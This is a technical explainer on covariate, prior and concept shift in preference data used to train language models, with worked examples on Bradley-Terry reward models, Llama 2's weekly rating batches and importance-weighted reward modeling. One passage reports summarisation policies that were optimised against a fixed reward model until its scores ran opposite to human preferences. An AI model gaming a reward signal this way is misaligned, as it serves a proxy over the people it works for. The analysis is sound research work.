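# Covariate, prior and concept shift in preference data

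## The three kinds of shift and what a preference label is

Preference data are records of which of two AI responses somebody liked better. Developers use them to train language models on tasks where nobody can write down a checkable right answer. They collect the data in batches, and between batches the prompts and the models that write the responses change. The people who judge the responses may also change, or change their minds. Machine-learning researchers call any such difference between two datasets dataset shift, and they distinguish three kinds, called covariate shift, prior shift and concept shift. They developed these terms for problems like fraud detection and medical diagnosis, where each example has an input and a label. The terms need some care when applied to preference labels, which are more unusual than diagnoses.

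### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a prompt asks why sunsets are red. One response says in a sentence that low sunlight crosses more air, which scatters the blue away. The other is a paragraph that also explains why short wavelengths scatter more and why the sky is blue at noon. A person reads both and picks the paragraph. The prompt, the two responses and the pick make one comparison. The pick is the comparison's label, and the person is the rater. If an AI system picks instead, it is called an AI judge.

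Real labels often start out with more detail than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, each rated by three to five people. The raters chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers then averaged the three ratings that agreed best and rounded the result. The usual training methods need only the direction of that result.

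Two raters can disagree about the same pair, so the thing to model is a probability: the chance that raters prefer one response to the other, given the prompt and both texts. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score and turns the difference between the scores into a preference probability. With q for the prompt, a and b for the responses and r for the score:

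P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(q, a) − r(q, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal scores, raters prefer each one 50% of the time. If the paragraph on sunsets scores 1.39 higher than the one-liner, raters prefer it 80% of the time, and if it scores 0.41 lower, they prefer it 40% of the time. These percentages depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them, and a score means little outside the prompt it belongs to.

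A reward model is a neural network that produces these scores. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. If the model gives the paragraph an 80% chance of being preferred, the loss for that comparison is 0.22 if the rater picks the paragraph and 1.61 if the rater picks the one-liner, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise its score minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

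Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result: for any score r, the policy that best trades score against the penalty is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Turned around, this gives the score in terms of the policy π:

r(q, a) = β log [π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q)] + β log Z(q)

Z(q) is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(q) cancels. Developers can therefore minimise the loss above directly on the comparisons, with β log [π/π_ref] in place of each score. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO).

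Training, with or without the reward model, starts from what Rafailov and colleagues describe as a static dataset of comparisons sampled from one human preference distribution. Pooling a batch from last year with one from this month can break that assumption in more than one way.

### The definitions and where they come from

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to standardize the field's terms. They found six other names for dataset shift and contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Hidetoshi Shimodaira had introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 for a change in the distribution of the inputs. Most later writers added the condition that the relation between input and label must stay the same. But a 2009 paper defined covariate shift by a change in that relation, and Nitesh Chawla co-wrote both that paper and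 the 2012 one.

Their scheme begins with an input x, a label y and the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the training data and the one where the model goes to work. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)  and  P(x, y) = P(x|y) P(y)

The joint distribution P(x, y) can always be factored as either P(y|x) P(x) or P(x|y) P(y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between the two according to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit-card fraud, by their account, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the input causes the label and P(y|x) P(x) is the natural factorization. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so the label causes the input and P(x|y) P(y) is the one to use.

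In their definition, covariate shift occurs only where inputs cause labels, and it means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) does not. In their illustration, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 afterwards, while the probability of the label at each x stays the same.

Prior shift, which many authors call label shift, occurs only where labels cause inputs. P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not: the disease becomes more common, but the sick look as the sick always looked. (The closing summary of the 2012 paper prints P(y|x) as the part that stays fixed. The formal definition and the worked example both have P(x|y), and they are the ones to follow.)

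Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. When inputs cause labels, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. When labels cause inputs, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same.

The causal condition matters because the same data can show one clean change under one split and two tangled changes under the other. Suppose 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a cough. When half of all patients are sick, a patient with a cough has an 89% chance of having the disease. When one in ten is sick, that chance is 47%. P(y|x) has fallen by almost half, though only the prevalence of the disease has changed. Someone who used the wrong split would report that the meaning of a cough had changed. We need to know the causes to tell which description will stay simple.

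*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, ties the terms to causes in the same way. It also warns that some assumption about what stayed fixed has to come from outside the data. For example, if the pictures stayed the same but all the "cat" and "dog" labels were swapped, nobody could detect the change from unlabelled pictures alone.

Both factors can also change at once, a case Moreno-Torres and colleagues list separately, under other types of shift. They say that such shifts are rarer than the rest and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". In preference data these shifts don't look rare, since a new batch usually brings new prompts and newer models along with any change in the raters. They are also a little less hopeless here, because a new batch of comparisons comes with labels, while much of the work on dataset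 shift assumes that new data come without them, as in the textbook's example.

Later authors have mostly dropped the requirement that P(x) stay fixed under concept shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides distribution shift into covariate, label and concept shift, but defines concept shift as a change in P(y|x), with no condition on the inputs. This looser definition suits preference data better because it lets us say whether a batch shows concept shift separately from whether its inputs changed.

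Moreno-Torres and colleagues also separate kinds of shift from their causes. One cause is selection bias, where the data-gathering method favours some examples over others. Another is a changing environment, such as a new season, a new city or an adversary who adapts. Selection that depends only on the inputs can produce covariate shift, selection that depends only on the labels can produce prior shift, and selection that depends on both can produce any of the three kinds. Purely random selection produces none.

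Developers routinely filter preference data by its labels. For an earlier Nvidia dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, discarded the 10% of tasks on which raters disagreed most, then excluded from training the 22% of samples whose average rating rounded to zero. There are good reasons to do this, chiefly to reduce noise, but the preferences that remain are more decided than those of the raters overall. A developer who tightens such a filter between two batches can therefore change P(y|x) in the training data even if no rater changes their mind. Hiring new raters and the passage of time are also causes of shift, but knowing the cause doesn't identify which factor changed.

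### Fitting the terms to comparisons

In the DPO paper, x is the prompt and y is a response, but in the work on dataset shift, x is everything the label depends on and y is the label. In the dataset-shift notation, x for a comparison is therefore the prompt together with both responses, and y records which response the rater preferred. P(y|x) is the preference probability, which the Bradley-Terry formula describes.

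The causal direction in preference data is fairly clear, because the texts exist before anyone judges them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a causal diagram in which the prompt and the two responses lead the rater to assign each response an unobserved reward, and the rewards determine the label. A comparison is therefore like fraud detection, where inputs cause labels, and two of the three terms apply directly. Covariate shift means that the prompts or responses change but raters would still judge any given pair as before, while concept shift means that raters would now judge the same pair differently.

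Either the prompts or the responses in a comparison can shift, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested each change separately. To test a change of prompts, it used comparisons of Reddit post summaries for training and comparisons of news article summaries for testing, with the same labellers for both. To test a change of responses, it used other models to write new answers for an existing dataset, and GPT-4 labelled the pairs by the dataset's original protocol. In both tests, DPO generalised worse than a separate reward model. These tests are about as close to pure covariate shift as experiments on preference data come, because the source of the labels stayed the same.

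The same split has guided the design of training methods. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the prompts and responses, P(x), as reliable and guards only against errors in the preference distribution, P(y|x). It argues that more data will resolve uncertainty about the inputs, but people's preferences will stay noisy no matter how many labels are collected.

Prior shift does not naturally apply to preference labels. By definition it requires the label to cause the input, but the two responses exist before the rater chooses between them. It does apply when an AI judge's verdicts stand in for human ones, with the human label as y and the verdict as the evidence for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that medical experts both ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers, so if nobody records who the rater was, a change in the mix of raters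 can look like a change in preferences.

### Why "first response preferred" stays at one half

A second, more mundane reason prior shift does not come up with raw comparisons is that it requires P(y) to change, and the raw label's P(y) normally cannot.

Collectors usually decide by a virtual coin toss which response to show first. Let p be the probability that raters prefer the paragraph on sunsets to the one-liner. Half the time the paragraph comes first and wins with probability p. The other half the one-liner comes first and wins with probability 1 − p. The share of "first response preferred" is therefore

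½ p + ½ (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Raters could swing from loving long answers to hating them and this share would not budge. Many datasets do away with it altogether by storing each pair as "chosen" and "rejected", so that the label survives only as the order of the two texts.

The share can differ from one half if position itself affects the choice or if the coin toss that set the order was not fair. If being first adds δ to a response's chance of winning, the share becomes ½ + δ. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 in 36.5%, and neither in the rest. HelpSteer2-Preference suggests that stronger models may have appeared second more often, or that raters may favour what they read last. Response 2 also received the higher individual helpfulness rating more often, 39.3% against 33.9%. That would fit uneven placement, but it is weak evidence because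 raters could also see both responses when they gave those ratings.

The order of the options generally has little effect on human raters. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, the average preference was −0.003. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in many languages, showed 10% of its pairs a second time with the options flipped, and its human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. AI judges vary much more. The AI judge in that study was as consistent as the human raters, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges picked the same slot in both orders, and so contradicted themselves, in 24% to 53% of pairs. If the share of first-slot wins drifts from one batch to the next, the cause should be sought in the interface, the judge or the coin toss that sets the order, because the drift isn't evidence about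 what people like.

### A label share that can move, and what it hides

A label's share can change only if the label keeps its meaning when the two responses swap places. "System A wins", "the longer response wins" and "tie" are all labels of this kind. Developers track shares like these, and a change in one naturally suggests that tastes have changed.

Suppose each label records whether the longer response wins, and raters prefer the longer response 80% of the time on factual questions and 40% of the time in casual chat. In the first batch, half the comparisons are factual, so the longer response wins 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of the time. In the next batch, users chat more and only a fifth of the comparisons are factual, so it wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% of the time. Longer responses now lose most comparisons. This is covariate shift, because the mix of comparisons changed while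 raters' preferences on each kind stayed the same.

If the mix instead stays half and half, but raters' preference for longer answers falls to 64% on factual questions and 32% in chat, the overall share is again 48%. This time the change is due to concept shift.

A prior shift, if one could occur, would also produce this figure. In the first batch, factual questions accounted for two thirds of the wins for longer responses and a quarter of the wins for shorter ones. A prior shift would keep those proportions fixed while lowering the overall share of wins for longer responses to 48%. The new mix of questions and the win rate on each kind can be calculated from these numbers.

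| Situation | Factual share of comparisons | Longer wins, factual | Longer wins, casual | Longer wins, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 64% | 32% | 48% |
| Prior shift | 45% | 71% | 29% | 48% |

So the label share alone cannot identify the kind of shift. It can also stay the same when both the prompts and the raters' preferences change. If factual questions fall to a fifth of the prompts while raters come to prefer the longer answer more often, 90% of the time on factual questions and 52.5% in chat, the overall figure stays at exactly 60%. The kind of shift matters in practice because every old label is still correct under covariate shift, where only the mix of prompts is wrong, whereas under concept shift the old labels describe preferences that raters no longer hold.

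The middle columns of the table distinguish the cases, but only because somebody recorded which comparisons were factual. Without that record, a developer sees only that the longer response's win rate fell from 60% to 48%, and the covariate shift looks just like a change of taste.

The percentages are invented, but real ratings show the same pattern. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to responses from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, a response longer by one standard deviation scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This difference grew by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.7 points larger in conversations on controversial topics. How much people reward length depends on what they ask, so a change in what they ask will change the overall share.

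Such shares differ widely between real datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred response was the longer one in six collections. It was 59% in the comparisons that the AI company Anthropic gathered on helpfulness, 43% in those it gathered on harmlessness, and between 34% and 56% in the other four. The drop from 59% to 43% cannot be read as a judgment on long answers, because the harmlessness raters saw different prompts, many of them written to provoke bad behaviour, and judged by a different standard. Le and colleagues call the differences among their datasets a compound shift and say that their figures cannot isolate a single cause.

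Even the people who collected the data sometimes cannot tell which kind of shift they have. In most of HelpSteer3, ratings cluster at "better" for one response or the other, but in the multilingual part they cluster around zero, where neither response is preferred. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The company that supplied the raters for all the other parts may have trained them to give strong judgments, while the multilingual raters came from a different company and hedged more often. This would be concept shift. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. This would be covariate shift.

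Their other data make both explanations less likely, because the same supplier and the same source of prompts have each produced both patterns. The programming part of HelpSteer3 also took its prompts from ShareGPT, yet its ratings are as decisive as the rest. The earlier HelpSteer2 ratings bunch around zero, although they came from Scale AI, which supplied the decisive raters for HelpSteer3. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to give both companies' raters the same multilingual comparisons.

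## Llama 2: newer responses change the ratings

Meta ran into the same ambiguity on a much larger scale while training the chat version of Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The ratings became less decisive from one batch of comparisons to the next. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports enough about the batches to show how far a change in responses can explain a change in ratings.

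### Fourteen weekly batches

Each rater wrote a prompt and then had to choose one of two responses, each from a different variant of the chat model. The rater then graded the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last three contain 45% of the total.

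As the data came in, Meta trained better reward models and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Each new version and its predecessor then wrote responses for the next round of comparisons. Touvron and colleagues report that over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better" and "unsure" ratings rose dramatically, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. They attribute this to better models giving raters pairs of equally good responses, which are hard to choose between.

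Meta kept changing the responses to train the reward model on text like the text it had to score. A reward model learns from responses by earlier chat models, but the next chat model writes differently because Meta has trained it to score well. Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this situation, so they gathered new comparisons with the latest chat model before each round of tuning. Meta paid for these new labels although reweighting the old comparisons would have been cheaper.

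*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already shown how badly an outdated reward model can fail. Researchers trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each one harder against the same fixed reward model. Raters liked the summaries better at first, but eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also supports using fresh responses, in this case to train AI judges. It compares judges trained on responses from three different models. All of them improved on held-out examples from their own source, but those trained on responses from models other than the policy brought no gains when researchers used them to train the policy.

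### How closer responses weaken the ratings

As the scores of two responses get closer, the Bradley-Terry probability approaches one half. Suppose an early pair of responses scores 3 and 1. The gap is 2, so raters prefer the better response σ(2) = 88% of the time. If a later pair scores 3.5 and 3, the gap is 0.5 and they prefer the better response only σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. The raters' choices are split more evenly on the later pair even though no rater has changed their mind.

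Better models weaken preferences only if their responses also become closer in quality, because raising both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. The responses may become closer because better models make fewer of the blunders that used to decide comparisons.

Bradley-Terry predicts which response a rater will prefer, but not by how much, so modeling Meta's four grades requires another assumption. Suppose a rater perceives the gap in quality between two responses with some random error, picks the one that seems better, and grades the pick by how large the gap seems. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Suppose also that the rater answers "negligibly better" when the perceived gap is below 0.5 and "significantly better" when it is above 3. As the true gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, "negligibly better" rises from 11% to 23% of ratings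 and "significantly better" falls from 28% to 11%. These cut-offs are invented, but they show how ratings can shift in the direction Meta's did when only the responses change.

Closer responses are also harder for a reward model to rank. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured how often their two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, agreed with the rater:

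| Reward model, on its own test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

In the weakest grade, both models score little better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of grades. If the four grades, from strongest to weakest, made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a batch, the helpfulness model would score 70%. With those shares reversed, it would score 62%, even though its accuracy within each grade would be unchanged. A developer who saw only the two totals might conclude that the reward model had become outdated.

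### What else changed between the batches

Meta's explanation amounts to covariate shift, and its handling of old data fits this. Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness batches, old and new, along with public datasets containing responses from other companies' models. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from the public data, as one would expect under covariate shift, although a mild concept shift might not have caused visible harm either.

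The prompts changed too. Meta asked raters to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The average example, counting the conversation so far, grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008. Touvron and colleagues attribute this growth to a deliberate increase in conversations with several turns, but the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last. Longer messages must account for most of the growth, and the average response did grow from 159 tokens to 259. Harder prompts and longer conversations are also covariate shift, but they suggest a less flattering explanation for close responses than steadily improving models, which is that both responses to a very hard prompt can be bad.

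The raters changed as well. Meta kept adding new ones, and those who stayed gained experience. New raters might hedge more, and experienced ones might notice flaws in a response that would once have impressed them. Either would be concept shift, and it could produce the same ratings. In the example above, keep the old responses, with their gap of 2, but make the raters more cautious, so that they answer "negligibly better" up to a perceived gap of 1 and "significantly better" only above 4.2:

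| Situation | "Negligibly better" | "Significantly better" | Better response wins | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old responses, old raters | 11% | 28% | 88% | 79% |
| Closer responses, old raters | 23% | 11% | 62% | 53% |
| Old responses, cautious raters | 22% | 10% | 88% | 79% |

The ratings in the last two rows are almost identical. If we treat the grade as the label, the cautious raters are a case of concept shift, even though the preference probability has stayed at 88%. This shift would not affect a method that uses only the direction of each choice, but it would have affected Meta's, which used the grades in training. Meta changed the usual loss to −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where the margin m was largest for "significantly better" and zero for "negligibly better". A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart, so the same pair of responses would get a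 smaller push if the raters were more cautious.

Meta also used grades to choose which comparisons to train its next generation of models on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same four-level scale, but this time Meta dropped pairs whose responses were graded as similar. If raters become more cautious and grade more pairs as similar, more of the data is lost.

Rater agreement, shown in the last column of the table, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the better response wins with probability p, two independent raters make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement falls to 53% when the responses get closer but stays at 79% when raters only grade more cautiously. Touvron and colleagues report that raters agreed more often on pairs with clearly different responses, but settling the question would require knowing how agreement changed from batch to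 batch, or having some of the early pairs rated again later. Without either, Meta's explanation is plausible, but its ratings cannot rule out concept shift, which is easier to study in the dated batches from its later social chatbots.

The Reddit project checked for "labeler drift", or change in the raters themselves. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people, so a shift in raters' preference between the two would have meant that the raters were changing. The preference stayed roughly constant. A stable average could still hide changes that cancel out, but it is better evidence about whether raters changed than Meta's ratings give.

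The same project also offers some support for Meta's explanation. The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. They agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. So newer models can make comparisons harder even for the people who wrote the instructions. But Meta drew each pair from two different variants, so its pairs were probably less alike than two samples from one policy.

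### Changing the prompts or the responses on purpose

Prompts, responses and raters all change together in weekly collection. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* comes closer to changing one at a time in its two tests, where DPO did worse than an ordinary reward model.

The test of new responses resembles Meta's situation. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. They then had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer UltraFeedback's validation prompts, one of which had gone through several more rounds of DPO. The test holds the prompts, the judge and its instructions fixed, assuming GPT-4 had not changed in the meantime. Because the judge was GPT-4, the test can't show how human raters would have reacted.

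The test of new prompts, which moved from Reddit posts to news articles, changed more than the prompts. Both sets of comparisons came from the Reddit project and its labellers, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* mentions separate instructions for news, which told raters to put less weight on fluent sentences and on matching the intent of the original. The test may therefore include some concept shift. The responses also changed, because a new article needs a new summary.

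A broader set of experiments from the same work shows more clearly how far the ordinary reward model leads DPO. The researchers trained models on one of three datasets and tested them on five others, which could differ in prompts, responses and label sources. After training on UltraFeedback, the ordinary Gemma-2B reward model fell from 77.5% accuracy on familiar data to 65.6% on the other datasets, and the DPO version fell from 74.8% to 62.0%. Across nine combinations of model and training set, the ordinary reward model was between 1.0 and 4.9 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports the same tendency and describes it as puzzling, because the two kinds of model can share the same data, loss function and language model, differing only in how they compute the reward.

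Moving from Reddit to news doesn't always lower a model's accuracy, and the effect can depend on how the model is trained. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), a DPO model was right on 65.9% of the Reddit comparisons and 67.3% of the news ones. A version trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, fell from 66.1% on Reddit to 61.8% on news.

Accuracy figures like these mean little without knowing how often raters agree with each other. The Reddit project measured both for its larger reward model, on pairs of summaries from three different models:

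| Comparisons | Reward model agrees with a rater | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, model trained on written examples | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| News, model trained on written examples | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Reddit, model trained on human feedback | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model's accuracy fell by more than seven points on summaries from the newest model, but the raters' agreement with each other fell by about ten. The size of that second fall is uncertain because the 60.4% agreement rate has a standard error of 5.9 points. Much of the lost accuracy probably reflects harder comparisons rather than a worse reward model. The reward model also benefited from earlier training on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from previous policies of the same type. Meta later collected this kind of fresh data every week.

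One way to remove the effect of rater disagreement is to change the texts and keep the old labels. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* by machine-translating English summary comparisons into French, Spanish and German. A reward model that was right 72.3% of the time on the English originals scored 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated and 64.4% with both. Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. But nobody rated the translations, and a clumsy one could make the better summary worse than the other, which would make the old label wrong.

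LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the texts by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. When they corrupted the responses slightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they corrupted them heavily, its confidence fell too, and matched its accuracy better than it had on the original texts. If new chat models have a similar effect, responses that differ only slightly from the training data are the risky ones, because the reward model will rate them less accurately without a matching drop in confidence.

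## Off-policy corrected reward modeling: reweighting old comparisons

A developer can keep the old comparisons and give some of them more weight, so that the weighted set resembles what the new policy writes, instead of collecting new labels every week as Meta did. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this with importance weights. "Off-policy" means that the training responses came from a different policy than the one now in training. The method, called OCRM, assumes pure covariate shift.

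### Why correct labels can still mislead

Even if raters would still give every old label, a reward model fitted to those labels may need correcting, depending on whether it can represent the true preference probabilities.

A reward model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the right probability for every pair. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weighting the loss of such a model brings no benefit when there is enough data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved the stronger result that, for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression, no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. The error on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of old examples. It also depends on how well the old data determine the parameters that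 matter for the new inputs. If the old data carry no information about one of those parameters, more of the same data won't help estimate it.

A misspecified model cannot be accurate on every input. The training loss averages over the training comparisons, so the model fits best where those comparisons are common. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that the resulting model can differ drastically from the best model for the new inputs.

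Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have enough parameters to be approximately well specified. That is plausible for a network's capacity in general, but an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, and some sets of preferences can't be fit by any assignment of scores, however many parameters the model has.

### A cycle of preferences

Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the training data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A 1.39 above B and B 1.39 above C, the gap that corresponds to an 80% preference. A is then 2.77 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, while the true rate is 20%.

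The labels were correct, and the model matched both pairs in its training data exactly. If the true rate for A against C had been 94%, the model would also have been right about that pair, which it had never seen. This is how a well-specified model handles covariate shift.

Now suppose the old policy wrote all three responses, with B 69% of the time and A and C 15% each. Excluding pairs of identical responses, 45% of its comparisons are A–B, 45% are B–C and 10% are A–C. The new policy rarely writes B, so 80% of its pairs are A–C, 10% are A–B and 10% are B–C. To make the old data match this new mix, each A–C comparison needs a weight of 8 and each of the others a weight of 0.22.

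| Comparisons behind the scores | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| A–B and B–C only | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Old policy's mix | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Old comparisons, reweighted to the new mix | 37% | 37% | 25% |

Reweighting brings the prediction for A–C close to the truth but predicts the wrong preference for the other two pairs. This is a good trade as long as the new policy rarely writes B. If B becomes common again, the scores will need refitting.

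*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that this dependence on the policy arises whenever Bradley-Terry scores cannot capture the preferences. Some other policy producing the same responses in different proportions would then lead to different best-fitting scores. This happens because the best fit only has to match each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. In the example, A wins 66% of the time against the old policy's output (counting A against itself as a tie). The scores fitted to the old mix reproduce that 66% exactly, although they rank A and C in the wrong order.

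Preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three raters rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Consistent raters can't produce a cycle in which every link is stronger than two thirds, because each rater agrees with at most two of the three links. The 80% in the example above would therefore need raters who contradict themselves. With links of 67%, scores fitted to the comparisons of A with B and B with C predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but the true rate is 33%. This error is smaller than in the example above, but the scores still rank A and C in the wrong order.

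Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the preference probability directly. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its output is the share of people who prefer the first response, whichever policy generated the pair. They conclude that developers could keep such a model from one round to the next and add data to it, whereas a reward model would need complete retraining.

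They also acknowledge a limit to the argument, which is that with finite data, a preference model is more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen most. In the cycle example, a preference model trained only on A–B and B–C comparisons could represent the true answer for A–C but would have no evidence for it. Their experiments compare the policies the two approaches produce but don't measure how well a preference model stays accurate when the policy changes, so the advantage remains theoretical.

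### Deriving the weight

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each old data point by the point's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The average of these weighted losses over the old data equals the average loss over the new data.

For a comparison, this probability has four factors: one for the prompt q, one for each response, and one for the label. If the policy samples both responses independently and the rater prefers a to b, the weight is

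w = [P(q) π_new(a|q) π_new(b|q) P(a preferred to b)] / [P(q) π_old(a|q) π_old(b|q) P(a preferred to b)]

The prompts come from the same source as before, so P(q) cancels. The raters' preferences are also the same as before, so P(a preferred to b) cancels, and this leaves

w = [π_new(a|q) π_new(b|q)] / [π_old(a|q) π_old(b|q)]

Both policies are language models, which can compute the probability of any text, so calculating the weight requires no new labels or responses. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the paragraph on sunsets and half as likely to write the one-liner, a comparison between those two responses gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

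The method assumes that there is no concept shift when it cancels the preference probability. If raters' preferences have changed, the weight keeps another factor, P_new(a preferred to b) / P_old(a preferred to b). Suppose raters used to prefer the paragraph to the one-liner 80% of the time and now prefer it 40% of the time. Old comparisons that the paragraph won should count half as much, and those that the one-liner won should count three times as much, because its share of wins has risen from 20% to 60%. The old data can't supply this factor, because the numerator depends on judgments that nobody has made yet. A change in the mix of raters is an exception if somebody recorded each rater's group. A developer who leaves the factor out will get a reward model that still predicts 80%, however many old comparisons there are.

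A change in the prompts would also leave a factor of P_new(q) / P_old(q), but this one is easier to handle because a developer can estimate it from unlabeled prompts.

Computing the weight also requires the old policy's probabilities, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation. Meta could not have computed these for the public comparisons it mixed into its training data if the responses came from other companies' closed models. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization, avoids the problem by multiplying the DPO loss by the new policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a correct importance weight only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response.

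### How far old comparisons can stretch

Ackermann and colleagues bound how far the reweighted reward model's loss on the new policy's responses can exceed the lowest loss that any setting of its parameters could reach on those responses. With high probability, the difference is at most a quantity that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows in proportion to the largest weight. One part of this quantity is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping that part the same requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

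Even moderate weights can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In the cycle example, the weights are only 8 and 0.22, but by the usual formula, 10,000 reweighted comparisons are about as informative as 1,550 fresh ones from the new policy.

The weights for whole responses can be enormous because they multiply over tokens. Suppose the new policy gives each token of two 106-token responses a probability 10% higher than the old policy did. The pair's weight is then 1.1 to the power 212, or about 600 million. For the optimal policy in the DPO derivation, the weights grow exponentially with the score, as exp(r/β). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) also makes this connection. With β at 0.05, the value in most of the OCRM experiments, a response that scores one point higher than another has a weight e^20 times as large, or about 485 million times. Training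 stops well short of this optimum, but it still shifts weight toward responses that the reward model rates highly and may overrate.

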